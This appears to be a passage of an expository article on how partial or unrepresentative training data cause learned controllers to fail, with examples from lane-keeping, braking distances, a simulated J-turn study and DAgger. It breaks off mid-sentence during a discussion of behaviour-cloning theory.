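# Partial and unrepresentative training data as a cause of failure in learned controllers

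## Learned controllers and the data behind them

A controller is the rule that turns sensor readings into a machine's next action. Thermostats, autopilots and cruise control all contain one. Engineers have traditionally written these rules by hand, often from equations that describe the machine. A learned controller gets its rule from data. A training program adjusts the numbers inside a flexible function, now usually a neural network, until the function's output fits recorded or simulated examples.

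Learning a controller from data is attractive when the input is something like a camera image, because nobody can write down a formula that turns a million pixels into a steering angle. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) names two difficulties of manual design: extracting useful features from rich sensor data and mapping those features to motor commands. Training handles both at once, but the result then depends entirely on the examples. In situations the examples don't cover, the controller still returns an action, but no evidence supports it.

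### A car that holds its lane

In one example, a car keeps itself in the middle of a motorway lane using a computer that receives data from a forward camera and a speed sensor and sets the steering angle twenty times a second. Control engineers call the system under control the plant, which here is the car, with its tyres and steering, and the road surface and wind that act on it. The state is the full description of the plant at one instant, enough to predict (up to chance) what a given action will do next. It includes the car's position across the lane, heading, speed, rate of turn and tyre grip, and the curve ahead. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the computer, in this case through the image and the speed reading. The action is the steering angle. The controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, maps the observation to the action.

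An observation can leave out parts of the state. A single image shows where the car is in the lane but not how fast it is drifting sideways, and the camera does not measure grip. Santana notes that the usual training methods still run on observations instead of states, though performance may suffer, and that using several recent observations or a network with memory can recover some of the lost performance.

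The steering angle moves the car, the car's new position changes the next image, and that image determines the next angle. This arrangement is a closed loop. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from fixed data sets, write the probability of a whole drive, or trajectory, as a product. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, T(s′|s,a) the probability that the plant then moves to state s′, and d₀ the distribution of starting states. The probability of the drive is

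d₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The policy's action at each step affects which state comes next. A human driver and a neural network will therefore encounter different states, even in the same car on the same road, so a recording of the human is an imperfect guide to the situations the network will meet.

### Four routes from data to a controller

The most direct way to train a controller is to have it imitate an expert's demonstrations, which is called behaviour cloning. A person drives while a recorder stores each image with the steering angle the person chose. Training then adjusts the network until its angles come close to the person's, typically by minimising the average squared difference. The expert can also be a scripted program, as Santana points out. Training commonly splits the drives into separate pairs of image and angle, which discards the order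 of events. The objective measures how closely the network agrees with the driver in the places where the driver went, not whether the car stays in its lane.

A carmaker may also have years of driving logs that nobody recorded to teach a controller. Offline reinforcement learning can use these logs with a reward, a number that scores each moment, for instance by penalising distance from the lane's centre. Each log entry holds a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The driver that produced the log, whether human or machine, is called the behaviour policy. The algorithm searches for the policy with the highest total reward, without further trials on the road. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the reason for this restriction with the example of a company that cannot put a potentially unsafe controller back on the road to collect better data, and so has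 to work from logs of human driving.

To beat the recorded drivers, the new policy must do something they did not do, so Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions. Answering them requires a variety of logged actions that competent drivers rarely supply. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020), the log has to include exploratory, even bad, actions that the behaviour policy would not ordinarily have taken.

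A simulator produces training data on demand. The controller learns by trial and error in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and engineers then transfer the result to the real car. Levine and colleagues call this pragmatic and often effective, though they also read its popularity as a sign of how deficient learning from fixed logs still was in 2020. Simulated data still have gaps, which come from whatever the programmers' equations omit. If those equations leave out aquaplaning, in which the tyres ride up on a film of water, the controller will never encounter it in simulation, however far it drives.

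Engineers can also use logged driving to train the simulator, fitting T itself, the plant's response to each action. A planner then tries many steering sequences inside the learned model, selects the one with the best predicted outcome, executes its first angle and starts again from the next observation. Alternatively, the model generates synthetic drives on which to train a policy. Control engineers have long done something similar, called system identification. The characteristic danger is model exploitation, which *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) ties to predicted drives that drift beyond what the data support. If the model wrongly predicts that a car grips ice at 130 km/h, a planner searching for the fastest safe sequence will tend to exploit that error, because the model rates driving at that speed on ice as both fast and safe.

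Projects can combine these routes, for example by cloning a driver first and refining the result in simulation.

### Describing what the data contain

The training distribution gives the probability of each situation, and of each action in it, under the process that gathered the data. The deployment distribution gives the corresponding probabilities when the controller is in use. It depends partly on the world, including weather, traffic and roads, and partly on the controller itself. For example, a network that drifts half a metre to either side of the lane's centre meets different situations from a driver who stays at the centre of the same road.

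The support of the data is the set of situations that the collection process had a nonzero probability of producing, whether or not they appear in the recorded data. If the data was recorded in Bavaria in July, hail is within the support even if no hailstorm occurred during recording, but a snow-covered motorway is, for practical purposes, outside it.

Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the situations and actions that matter in deployment. It is defined relative to a target policy, since a log that covers a cautious policy well may cover a fast one badly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* uses the best possible policy as the target and expresses the mismatch as a single coefficient. Such coefficients are based on the ratio between how often the policy visits a combination of state and action and how often that combination appears in the data. If the new policy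 spends 5% of its time in a combination that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio there is 50. If the data never contain the combination, the ratio is infinite, and learning cannot improve the policy without further assumptions. Most early theory required a bound on this ratio for every policy one might consider, which *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* (2023) calls a strong assumption.

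Safety engineers distinguish between completeness and representativeness. The glossary in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, defines a data set as complete if it sufficiently covers the entire space of the operational design domain (the written statement of the conditions in which the system is to operate). The developer must specify the data requirements that determine what counts as sufficient. The glossary defines a data set as representative when the distribution of its key characteristics is similar to that of the actual inputs. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction more sharply, treating completeness as whether the data span the combinations of conditions and representativeness as whether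 they follow a prescribed distribution.

Stefani and colleagues compare the data with a distribution that developers fix for each parameter in advance, using real-world records if they exist and simulation, physical assumptions or expert judgement if not. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, compare the data with the conditions the vehicle will encounter inside its design domain, and treat that distribution as unknown. If developers specify 3% of driving on ice but the cars go to a region with 15%, data that match the specification are representative by the first standard but not by the second. A claim of representativeness therefore has to state its target distribution.

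### Partial data and unrepresentative data

Training data are partial when they leave out something relevant, and unrepresentative when they include it in the wrong proportion. The invented figures below break down 1,000 hours of driving by road surface and speed, first for the conditions the car will meet and then for two logs. One log comes from a company's test drivers, who were not allowed to exceed 50 km/h on ice. The other comes from a fleet that drove mostly on motorways in good weather.

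| Surface and speed | Target, hours | Test-driver log, hours | Motorway log, hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dry, up to 50 km/h | 350 | 355 | 150 |
| Dry, above 50 km/h | 400 | 405 | 800 |
| Wet, up to 50 km/h | 120 | 120 | 20 |
| Wet, above 50 km/h | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Icy, up to 50 km/h | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Icy, above 50 km/h | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The test-driver log is partial because it has no data on fast driving on ice, but by an ordinary measure it is very nearly representative. Total variation distance, one of the measures that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use, is half the sum of the absolute differences in share. It is 1% for the test-driver log and 40% for the motorway log, which does include fast driving on ice. A log can therefore have a small overall distance and still lack data for some conditions, and having data for every condition doesn't make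 a log representative.

Counting hours for one variable at a time would also miss the gap in fast driving on ice. The test-driver log has 20 hours on ice against a target of 30, and 505 hours above 50 km/h against a target of 510, so both conditions are present. EASA defines a corner case as a situation in which at least two parameters have values that are rare on their own. Fast driving on ice does not meet this definition, because more than half of the driving in the target is above 50 km/h.

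A zero in such a table can be due to chance, but it usually has another cause, and more recording under the same rule will not fill the cell. If each hour independently had a 1% chance of including fast driving on ice, the probability of finding none in 1,000 hours would be about 1 in 23,000. The real probability would be higher, because icy hours tend to cluster.

The distinction between unrepresentative and partial data also determines what can be done with the data already in hand. Training can count each of the motorway log's five hours of fast driving on ice twice to restore the target share, though this adds no new evidence. If the log had no such hours, reweighting could not help. *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL* makes a related distinction between partial data coverage and distribution shift. Under partial coverage, the log may hold samples from only parts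 of the space of states and actions. Distribution shift is the difference between what the recorded policy visits and what the learned policy visits, and it can occur even when the log has samples from every part of that space.

### Kinds of gap

Surface and speed are conditions, and conditions are only one of the places where data run out.

| Kind of gap | Example on the lane-keeping car | Can inspection of the recorded data find it? |
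|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | No hour on snow | Yes, if the log labels the surface and someone has listed snow as a condition to look for |
| Missing combination | Ice occurs and speeds above 50 km/h occur, but never together | Yes, by counting combinations |
| Missing recovery state | No image from a car already halfway over the lane marking | In part: the absence is visible, but not which of these states the new controller will reach |
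| Missing action | On one bend every driver held the same speed and nobody braked | Yes, though the effect of braking there remains unknown |
| Missing sensor or variable | No instrument measured tyre grip or tread depth | No |
| Wrong proportions | Ice fills 1% of the log and 3% of real driving | Not from the log alone; it takes outside figures |

It is hard to judge which recovery states the training data should cover, because that depends on a controller that does not yet exist when the recording ends. An inspector can see that the expert never crossed the marking, but not whether the network will cross it or at what angle, since that depends on the network's own errors.

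An unrecorded variable is harder still to detect. If half the fleet ran on worn tyres and nobody noted it, the same image, speed and steering angle may lead to two different paths, even when the data cover every combination of surface and speed. EASA calls such data "novelty", meaning that they lie inside the design domain as currently described but would fall outside it if the description included a missing parameter. Unexplained scatter in the outcomes might hint at the omission, but sensor noise would also produce scatter. Differences in equipment raise a related problem, since old images do not show that the production car will carry a different camera. The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) recommends a recording chain as close as possible to the one used in operation.

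The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population without knowing the population's distribution. In practice, weather records and traffic counts give an estimate of that distribution. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include the uncertainty of such estimates in their result and report representativeness as an interval, which seems more honest when outside data are limited.

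These gaps matter more in a closed loop than in one-off prediction, because a controller's errors affect its later inputs. Mislabelling one photograph doesn't change which photograph a program receives next, but a steering error changes what the camera records next. At 90 km/h, a car heading one degree off course moves about 44 centimetres sideways every second. This takes it towards positions that are rarer in the data, where the controller is more likely to make further errors that compound the first.

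## Operating conditions missing from the data

Training scores a network only on recorded examples. If a driving log has no wet roads, the training loss doesn't measure performance on them, so two networks with the same loss can steer quite differently in the rain. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states more generally that, for any finite range of training inputs, infinitely many processes match as closely as one likes inside the range and differ by any amount outside it. One of its examples compares the sine function with a five-term polynomial approximation. The polynomial stays within 0.007 of the sine between −π and π, a difference that ordinary sensor noise would hide, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is 11.9.

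The training data don't determine which candidate function is correct outside their range, so the controller's output there depends on the form of the model and on the training procedure.

### How different models continue beyond their data

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then returns that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The function computed by a network of these units is made of flat pieces joined at creases, and beyond the last crease it continues in a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the straight part begins almost immediately outside the training range. They trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions along directions leading away from the origin. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation.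 They also proved that in two-layer networks that are infinitely wide and learn in infinitesimally small steps, the slope approaches a constant, with the difference shrinking in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin.

Linear extrapolation works poorly for nonlinear quantities. A car's braking distance, for example, grows with the square of its speed. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, typical of dry asphalt, it is v²/(2 × 0.9 × 9.81), or 23 m from 20 m/s and 91 m from 40 m/s. A network that fits the data up to 20 m/s and then continues along the tangent would predict 68 m from 40 m/s, and a controller that relied on it would brake 23 m too late. Xu and colleagues saw the same kind of failure with quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but their networks extrapolated linear functions well.

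Other units behave differently, and not always as their shape suggests. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a GELU network's output grew in both directions. The GELU, a smoothed relative of the ReLU, approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, which might suggest that the output would grow in one direction and level off in the other.

Layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread, prevents this growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that, in infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one such step keeps the average output bounded however far the input lies from the data. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs of unlimited size. In the paper's experiments with ordinary small networks, the plain network's output continued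 the trend at the edge of the data, while the normalised networks' outputs soon levelled off. The bound is meant for cases such as a robot arm whose camera records brighter pixels than any in training and whose controller then applies an extreme voltage. The paper calls the bound a certificate of safety, which seems too strong for steering, because a car's steering already has a mechanical stop and an angle within the bound can still be wrong.

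With camera images, the output may instead drift towards a constant. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight data sets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended towards the single answer that would work best if given for every input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed offsets largely determined the output. For a lane-keeping network trained on squared error, the best single answer is the average recorded steering angle. On a motorway, that average is close to straight ahead, so an unfamiliar image in a bend would tend to produce too little steering. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network.

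This does not contradict the straight-line result, because Xu and colleagues follow an input as it grows without limit, as a measured speed might. A camera has a maximum brightness, and an unfamiliar image usually differs from familiar ones more in its pattern than in the size of its pixel values.

Gaussian processes, which control engineers often use when data are scarce, make the fallback explicit. The engineer chooses a prior mean m(x), the output to expect before seeing any data, and a kernel k(x,x′), which sets how closely the outputs at two inputs go together. Given recorded inputs X and outputs y, the prediction at a new input x is

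m(x) + k(x,X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ (y − m(X)),

where K holds the kernel values between recorded inputs, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. Common kernels fall towards zero with distance, so far from the data the second term vanishes and m(x) remains. Suppose the kernel is exp(−d²/2ℓ²) with a length scale ℓ of 5 m/s, and a single noise-free record at 20 m/s requires 2° more steering than the prior. The record adds 1.2° at 25 m/s and only 0.02° at 35 m/s.

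Outside the training data, a learned controller's behavior depends on its prior. *How Training Data Impacts Performance in Learning-based Control* (2020) uses a known physical model as the prior mean, which gives the controller a sensible fallback. In *Incremental Skill Learning of Stable Dynamical Systems* (2020), the learned control input goes to zero far from the demonstrated positions. This may be harmless for a robot arm that is otherwise stable, but a car with zero steering input in a bend will leave the road.

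The contrast between networks and Gaussian processes comes from their kernels. Ziomek and colleagues build on an earlier result that the average prediction of an infinitely wide trained network equals that of a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. For plain ReLU networks, that kernel and the predictions both grow with distance instead of fading.

### A wet bend

Tyre grip is one reason even a sensible extrapolation from the training data can fail. On a level road, a car's lateral acceleration cannot exceed the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) uses friction coefficients of 0.9 for clear weather and 0.6 for rain in its simulations, which give limits of about 8.8 and 5.9 m/s².

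A car on a bend of radius R at speed v needs a lateral acceleration of v²/R. For a 50 m bend at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that is 8.0 m/s², which the tyres can provide on the dry road but not on the wet one. The tightest arc the car can follow at that speed in the wet has a radius of 68 m, so after one second it is about a metre outside its intended path. Turning the wheel further does not help, because the tyres are already producing as much sideways force as they can.

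If the drivers in a dry-road log stayed within the tyres' grip, the log contains no data on the limit beyond which the tyres slide. In such a log, the car's turning increases roughly in proportion to steering. Gripping and sliding are different operating regimes, the control engineering term for ranges of conditions in which the controlled system behaves in one characteristic way. A ReLU network trained only on gripping would extrapolate the same linear relationship into sliding. A Gaussian process would return to its prior, which would include the grip limit only if an engineer had put it there.

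The car should enter the bend below 17 m/s (62 km/h). Braking partway round works poorly because braking and steering share the same friction. The combined force on a tyre cannot exceed the friction coefficient times the load on the tyre, and at 17 m/s in the wet, cornering alone uses almost all of that force. A controller that copies dry-road drivers has no example of a driver slowing down early to allow for reduced grip.

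### Conditions that never occurred together

Now suppose the log does include wet roads, but only at low speed. The braking distances below come from the same formula as before.

| Road surface | From 10 m/s | From 20 m/s |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dry, friction 0.9 | 5.7 m | 22.7 m |
| Wet, friction 0.6 | 8.5 m | 34.0 m, not in the log |

The log includes both surfaces and both speeds, but not the wet surface at the higher speed. A model that adds 2.8 m to the dry braking distance at any speed fits the three recorded combinations exactly, and so does one that multiplies the dry distance by 1.5. For the missing combination, the first predicts 25.5 m and the second predicts the correct 34.0 m. Counting combinations would reveal the gap, but not which model to trust there.

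Xu and colleagues give a condition under which a ReLU network avoids this problem. If the true function is linear and the training distribution includes points in every direction from the origin, a wide two-layer network converges to that function everywhere as the amount of data grows. Missing combinations of inputs break this condition, and their example is a photograph collection in which camels appear only in deserts. In their experiments, errors outside the training data were much larger when one input stayed fixed or when some inputs took only negative values.

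Engineers can sometimes supply the missing structure. If the network receives v² divided by friction as an input, braking distance becomes a linear function of that input, and the empty cell matters much less. Xu and colleagues recommend building such task-specific curves into the inputs or the architecture. This requires knowing the right formula and, in this case, measuring friction, which the lane-keeping car cannot do.

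### The J-turn study

In a J-turn, a reversing car spins through 180° and drives away forwards. In *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers*, Azdam, Doma and Arab (2025) had language-model agents propose commands for the turn's five phases, run them in the CARLA driving simulator and revise them after each trial. A simulated sedan finished within 10° of the 180° target in 90.11% of trials. According to Chandra Shekar and colleagues, these trials used only dry asphalt and a single starting condition.

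Chandra Shekar and colleagues then tested a controller from this line of work, G-Maneuver, in 1,152 simulated trials. The trials covered every combination of four kinds of weather, four waiting times between placing the car in the scene and starting the manoeuvre, four reverse speeds at which steering begins, three heading changes at which counter-steering begins, day and night, and three lengths of driving after the turn. They accepted a trial if the car turned 180°, give or take 10°, while the controller was active and had stopped spinning and sliding by the time the controller handed over. They counted the car as having stopped spinning and sliding if its rotation rate was at most 20° per second and its sideslip angle at most 15° throughout the last half second.

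The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%) and met both requirements in 195 (16.9%). It turned too little in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30°, and too far in 271.

Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute almost all of the fall from 90.11% to the test conditions. But their grid also varied the two switching thresholds, for reverse speed and heading change. These belong to the controller's schedule, so the grid tested twelve versions of the controller. A fair test of the effect of a new road or starting state would keep the thresholds at their original values. Neither paper states those values, and Chandra Shekar and colleagues give no acceptance rate for them. They plot 98 runs under the development conditions but do not score them with the new acceptance test.

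The results can still be partly separated by wait time using the published rates. No trial with the shortest wait, 0.5 seconds, passed, so the counts and the two rates for longer waits below can be calculated from the published rates.

| Trials | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole grid | 195 of 1,152 | 16.9% |
| Clear or cloudy weather | 116 of 576 | 20.1% |
| Clear or cloudy weather, wait of 2.5 s or more | 116 of 432 | 26.9% |
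| Best pair of thresholds | 54 of 96 | 56.2% |
| Best pair of thresholds, wait of 2.5 s or more | 54 of 72 | 75.0% |

Even on a dry road with a longer wait, the rate averaged only 27% across the twelve pairs of thresholds, so weather and an early start cannot explain most of the fall. The thresholds matter a great deal, and six pairs had no accepted trials. With the best pair, the car may have succeeded in every trial that had a longer wait and no fog, since the totals allow for all 54 of them. The original pair may have done better or worse than the best pair.

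The comparison with 90.11% is also weakened because that figure comes from a process that kept revising its commands between trials, while each trial on the grid ran a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule might not reach 90% even under the original conditions.

The strongest evidence that an unfamiliar condition caused failures is the waiting time, since starting after 0.5 seconds failed in all weathers and with all thresholds. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car was probably still settling on its suspension. The evidence on weather is weaker. The success rate in rain was 22.6%, slightly better than in clear and cloudy weather. In fog it was 4.9%, but the car was already rolling when the manoeuvre began in those trials, so the fog may not explain the low rate.

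The rain result is also doubtful as evidence about real tyres. Peak lateral acceleration averaged 17.0 m/s² in the accepted trials, almost twice what a friction coefficient of 0.9 permits. After comparing the simulation with a real car, the authors concluded that the simulation's handling of suspension and load transfer was probably at fault. Because the simulated car exceeds the friction limit on a dry road, it provides little evidence about the effect of lowering that limit.

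The effect of one threshold depended on the other. Switching to counter-steering later helped when the reverse speed was 10 m/s, but at 6 m/s it prevented the car from completing the turn. Tests that changed one threshold at a time could have missed this. The ranking of threshold pairs also depended on the score used. The test software's score allowed an error of 25° and counted any turning after the controller had handed over. By that score, the best pair was 18 m/s with 105°, at 54.2%, although no trial with that pair completed the turn while the controller was active.

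### Missing data or failure to fit

A controller can also fail in conditions that its training data include. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to make a simulated 80 kg humanoid robot copy recorded human movements, using 55,482 clips totalling about 176 hours. A baseline controller trained with the published SONIC recipe tracked 98.48% of the training set. Its success rate was lower on two groups of difficult motions from that set, at 96.41% for fast, forceful motions and 90.60% for those that demand careful balance. Some failures persisted even when the researchers trained a controller on only the failed clips.

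Jiang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward, which penalised effort and abrupt changes in action and so discouraged the forceful movements that some clips require. Removing those penalties, with the same data and number of training iterations, raised success to 98.75% on the fast motions and 93.61% on the balance motions. The resulting commands were too jerky for a real robot, but the comparison shows that the original reward had kept the controller from learning motions already in its training data. On the balance motions, early versions of the controller fell over before reaching any state they could learn from. Jiang and colleagues therefore reduced gravity at the start of training and restored it gradually, and the expert trained this way reached 92.99% on those motions.

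Failures can be sorted by what fixes them. If training more often on a difficult clip solves the problem, the cause was how the training data was allocated. If that does not help but changing the reward or the curriculum does, the cause was the training recipe. This sorting excludes clips with faulty recordings and motions that the robot physically cannot perform.

Engineers can test whether an entirely missing condition contributed to a failure by adding it to the data, retraining, and comparing the old and new controllers on fresh trials in that condition. The network, the reward and the amount of training should stay the same. Because more data of any kind might improve the result, it helps to train a third controller with an equal amount of extra data from familiar conditions. If only the controller trained on the new condition improves, missing data were a cause. If that controller does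 not improve and still performs badly on the added examples, it has failed to fit them.

Neither explanation applies when the task is impossible. A controller that can only steer cannot learn from wet-road data to take the 50 m bend at 20 m/s, because no steering angle achieves it. For the J-turn controller, the test would be to refine the commands with 0.5-second starts included and then rerun the grid at the resulting thresholds.

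A failure to fit may also be temporary. Jiang and colleagues had limited computing power and say that longer training could change their results. They also discuss OmniTrack, an earlier system that first converts recorded motions into ones the robot can physically perform. It covered a wide range of forceful motions with a single controller, which they say partly contradicts their findings.

### When controllers cope with new conditions

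Learned controllers work in some conditions missing from their training data. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) sets out assumptions under which a model can provably handle inputs outside its training data. The guarantee depends on how smoothly the underlying process varies, how far the input lies outside the data and how strongly the change affects the input. For a driving controller, a slightly darker evening is a much easier case than a road where the tyres begin to slide.

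Developers can also widen the data through domain randomisation, which means training in simulation and drawing physical properties such as friction, mass and sensor delay at random for each run. If friction varies between 0.5 and 1.0, the training range includes a wet road at 0.6, even if no car ever recorded one. Drawing the properties independently also gives every combination within the ranges some chance of occurring, which addresses the empty cell in the braking table. The data still lacks variation in any property that the developers leave fixed.

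Jiang and colleagues tested their controllers under randomised physics on motions that were not in the training set. The baseline succeeded on 98.18% of ten hours of new clips from one of the collections used in training, and on 91.81% of a harder set of 227 clips. Their final controller raised these rates to 99.26% and 94.89% without additional motion data. However, the new clips resembled the training clips. The same robot performed them in simulation, and the harder set consisted of walking, turning, bending, squatting and reaching, which a training set with 176 hours of human movement would be expected to cover. The results show that the controller can handle new sequences of movement, but the researchers did not test it on an unfamiliar body and had no systematic results from a real robot.

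Another approach is to use a large pretrained model. The language model that Azdam and colleagues used needed no retraining to produce J-turns, and the same method reached 90.11% with the sedan and 70.57% with a sports coupe. Median errors were similar, at 5.4° for the sedan and 7.0° for the coupe, but the coupe had more very bad turns, and its mean error was 21.4°, compared with 9.1° for the sedan. The model's weights stayed fixed, but its commands changed because the agents received feedback from trials in each car. The simulator, the target and the five phases were also the same for both cars. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the method can adapt quickly with a little new data than that it can succeed without any.

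There is also some evidence of transfer to a real vehicle. Chandra Shekar and colleagues recorded two J-turns by a Mini Cooper S in a car park at about 6 m/s. They chose that speed because the simulation predicted that the turn could succeed safely at it. The car turned through 179.3° and 170.7°, both within tolerance. Its peak sideslip of 87.6° was close to the simulated value of about 85°, but its roll and the forces on it did not match the simulation. The simulation predicted the shape of the turn at a speed where the real tyres used at most about half of the available friction.

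## States the controller reaches by its own mistakes

Even on a dry road in familiar weather, a controller that steers slightly wrong can reach states its training data doesn't cover. Recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of recovery, so a network trained to copy them learns little about how to correct the car's course after its own errors.

Statisticians call this covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs changes while the right answer for each input stays the same. A car half a metre off centre needs the same correction in training and in use, but the training data has no example of it because the human driver never drifted that far.

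### ALVINN and its shifted images

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) traces this problem back to Dean Pomerleau's early work on neural networks that drive. In the late 1980s at Carnegie Mellon University, he trained a small network called ALVINN to steer a van from a coarse camera image. A later version learned by watching a human driver, who kept the van near the middle of the road, so the recording contained almost no examples of returning there.

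Pomerleau made the missing examples in software. His program shifted and rotated each camera image until it looked like the view from a van to the left or right of its real position, then paired the new image with a steering angle that would bring the van back. This method needs no extra driving, but it only works where the programmer can calculate both the view and the correction. Shifted images can't represent a van that has begun to skid, for example.

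### How one mistake can cost the rest of the drive

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much damage such errors could do. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. Let e be the probability that the network's action differs from the expert's in a state from the expert's own driving, and let T be the number of steps. For simplicity, let e be the same at every step.

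Until its first mistake, the network has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the states where e applies. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is at most te. Now suppose the worst, that every step from the first mistake onwards is lost. The expected number of lost steps is then at most

e + 2e + 3e + … + Te = eT(T + 1)/2, or roughly eT²/2.

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the loss is about 5 steps. If each mistake affected only its own step, the loss would be 0.1 steps. The lane-keeping car steers twenty times a second, so 100 steps take five seconds. The table extends the calculation to longer drives, and its third column gives the exact expected loss when mistakes are independent and there is no recovery.

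| Length of drive | Each mistake costs one step | No recovery, exact | eT²/2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 steps (5 s) | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 400 steps (20 s) | 0.4 | 70.5 | 80 |
| 1,200 steps (1 min) | 1.2 | 502 | 720 |

The last column runs ahead of the exact figure because te counts a drive with two mistakes twice. Ross and colleagues give the bound in the looser form T²e, and they cite problems in which the loss really does grow with the square of T. In one, a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. Given correct earlier items, it errs with probability e. When it has to rely on its own earlier answers, the expected number of mistakes is

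T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(T+1))/(4e) + 1/2,

which comes to 4.7 for the same e and T. The formula fits a task where one mistake makes every later answer wrong until a second mistake happens to reverse it, so an accidental way back hardly lowers the total.

The argument rests on four assumptions. First, the error rate e is measured on expert driving that was not used for training, since the rate on the training images may be much lower. Second, the controller either agrees with the expert or does not, which suits a choice between buttons better than a steering angle. Third, the penalty for any single step is at most one unit. Fourth, the controller never recovers after its first mistake. This is the most pessimistic assumption, because a car that has drifted ten centimetres is usually still in a place where its network steers sensibly.

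Ross and colleagues replace that last premise with a bound u on the extra cost one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the network errs with probability e in the states it reaches itself, the extra cost over the whole drive is at most uTe. With u = 5 and the figures above, that is half a step. But this bound is small only if the error rate is low in the network's own states, and training on a recording of the expert cannot ensure that.

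### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to collect the missing states:

1. The expert drives, and a first network learns from the recording by behaviour cloning.
2. The network drives. The computer records the states it reaches, including the ones it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert gives the action that he or she would have taken in each of those states.
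4. Training adds the new pairs to all the earlier data and fits a new network to the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developers keep the network that does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert can also take the controls at random moments, because a poor first network may otherwise fill the data with situations that a better network would never get into.

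The guarantee applies to the best network of the series. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, with unlimited driving in each round, its average error in the states it reaches is at most ε + O(1/T), where ε is the error of the single policy that best fits all the states collected so far. The proof requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which a linear controller with a suitable squared-error loss has but a deep network does not. The guarantee is also weak if no single policy can match the expert in all those states, because ε is then large.

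Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so karts can fall off the edge. A linear controller steered five times a second from images reduced to 25 by 19 pixels, and a human gave the correct steering. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. A controller trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more laps, because those laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

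In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's state. Controllers trained only on its play often ended up pressed against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before obstacles, so its play contained no examples of how to get free, and more of it didn't help. DAgger's controller travelled an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,250 units long. The average rose to 3,030 when the expert took over some of the time in early rounds.

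Both games show that the amount of data was not the problem. The remedy, however, is harder to apply with a human expert. The Mario experiment collected 5,000 data points in each of 20 rounds, so the expert had to label 100,000 situations, which is easy for a program but a lot of work for a person. A human driver would also have to give the right steering angle while the car followed the network's angle, without feeling the effect of the answer. The most serious difficulty is that the network has to make mistakes while driving. This is unacceptable on a public motorway without a safety driver, and in simulation the recorded states are only as realistic as the simulator.

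### Does a longer drive have to be worse?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that theorists had overrated the effect of length. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the expert's action. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The sum of these losses over a drive equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the network would have chosen the expert's entire sequence of actions, so it measures how well the network matches the expert over the whole drive.

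Their proof counts the drives in which the network and the expert disagree at least once. Up to the first disagreement the two drives are identical. It therefore makes no difference whether one counts along the expert's drives or along the network's, and the shift from one set of states to the other drops out. If 10% of drives contain a disagreement, the network loses at most the full reward of those drives. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

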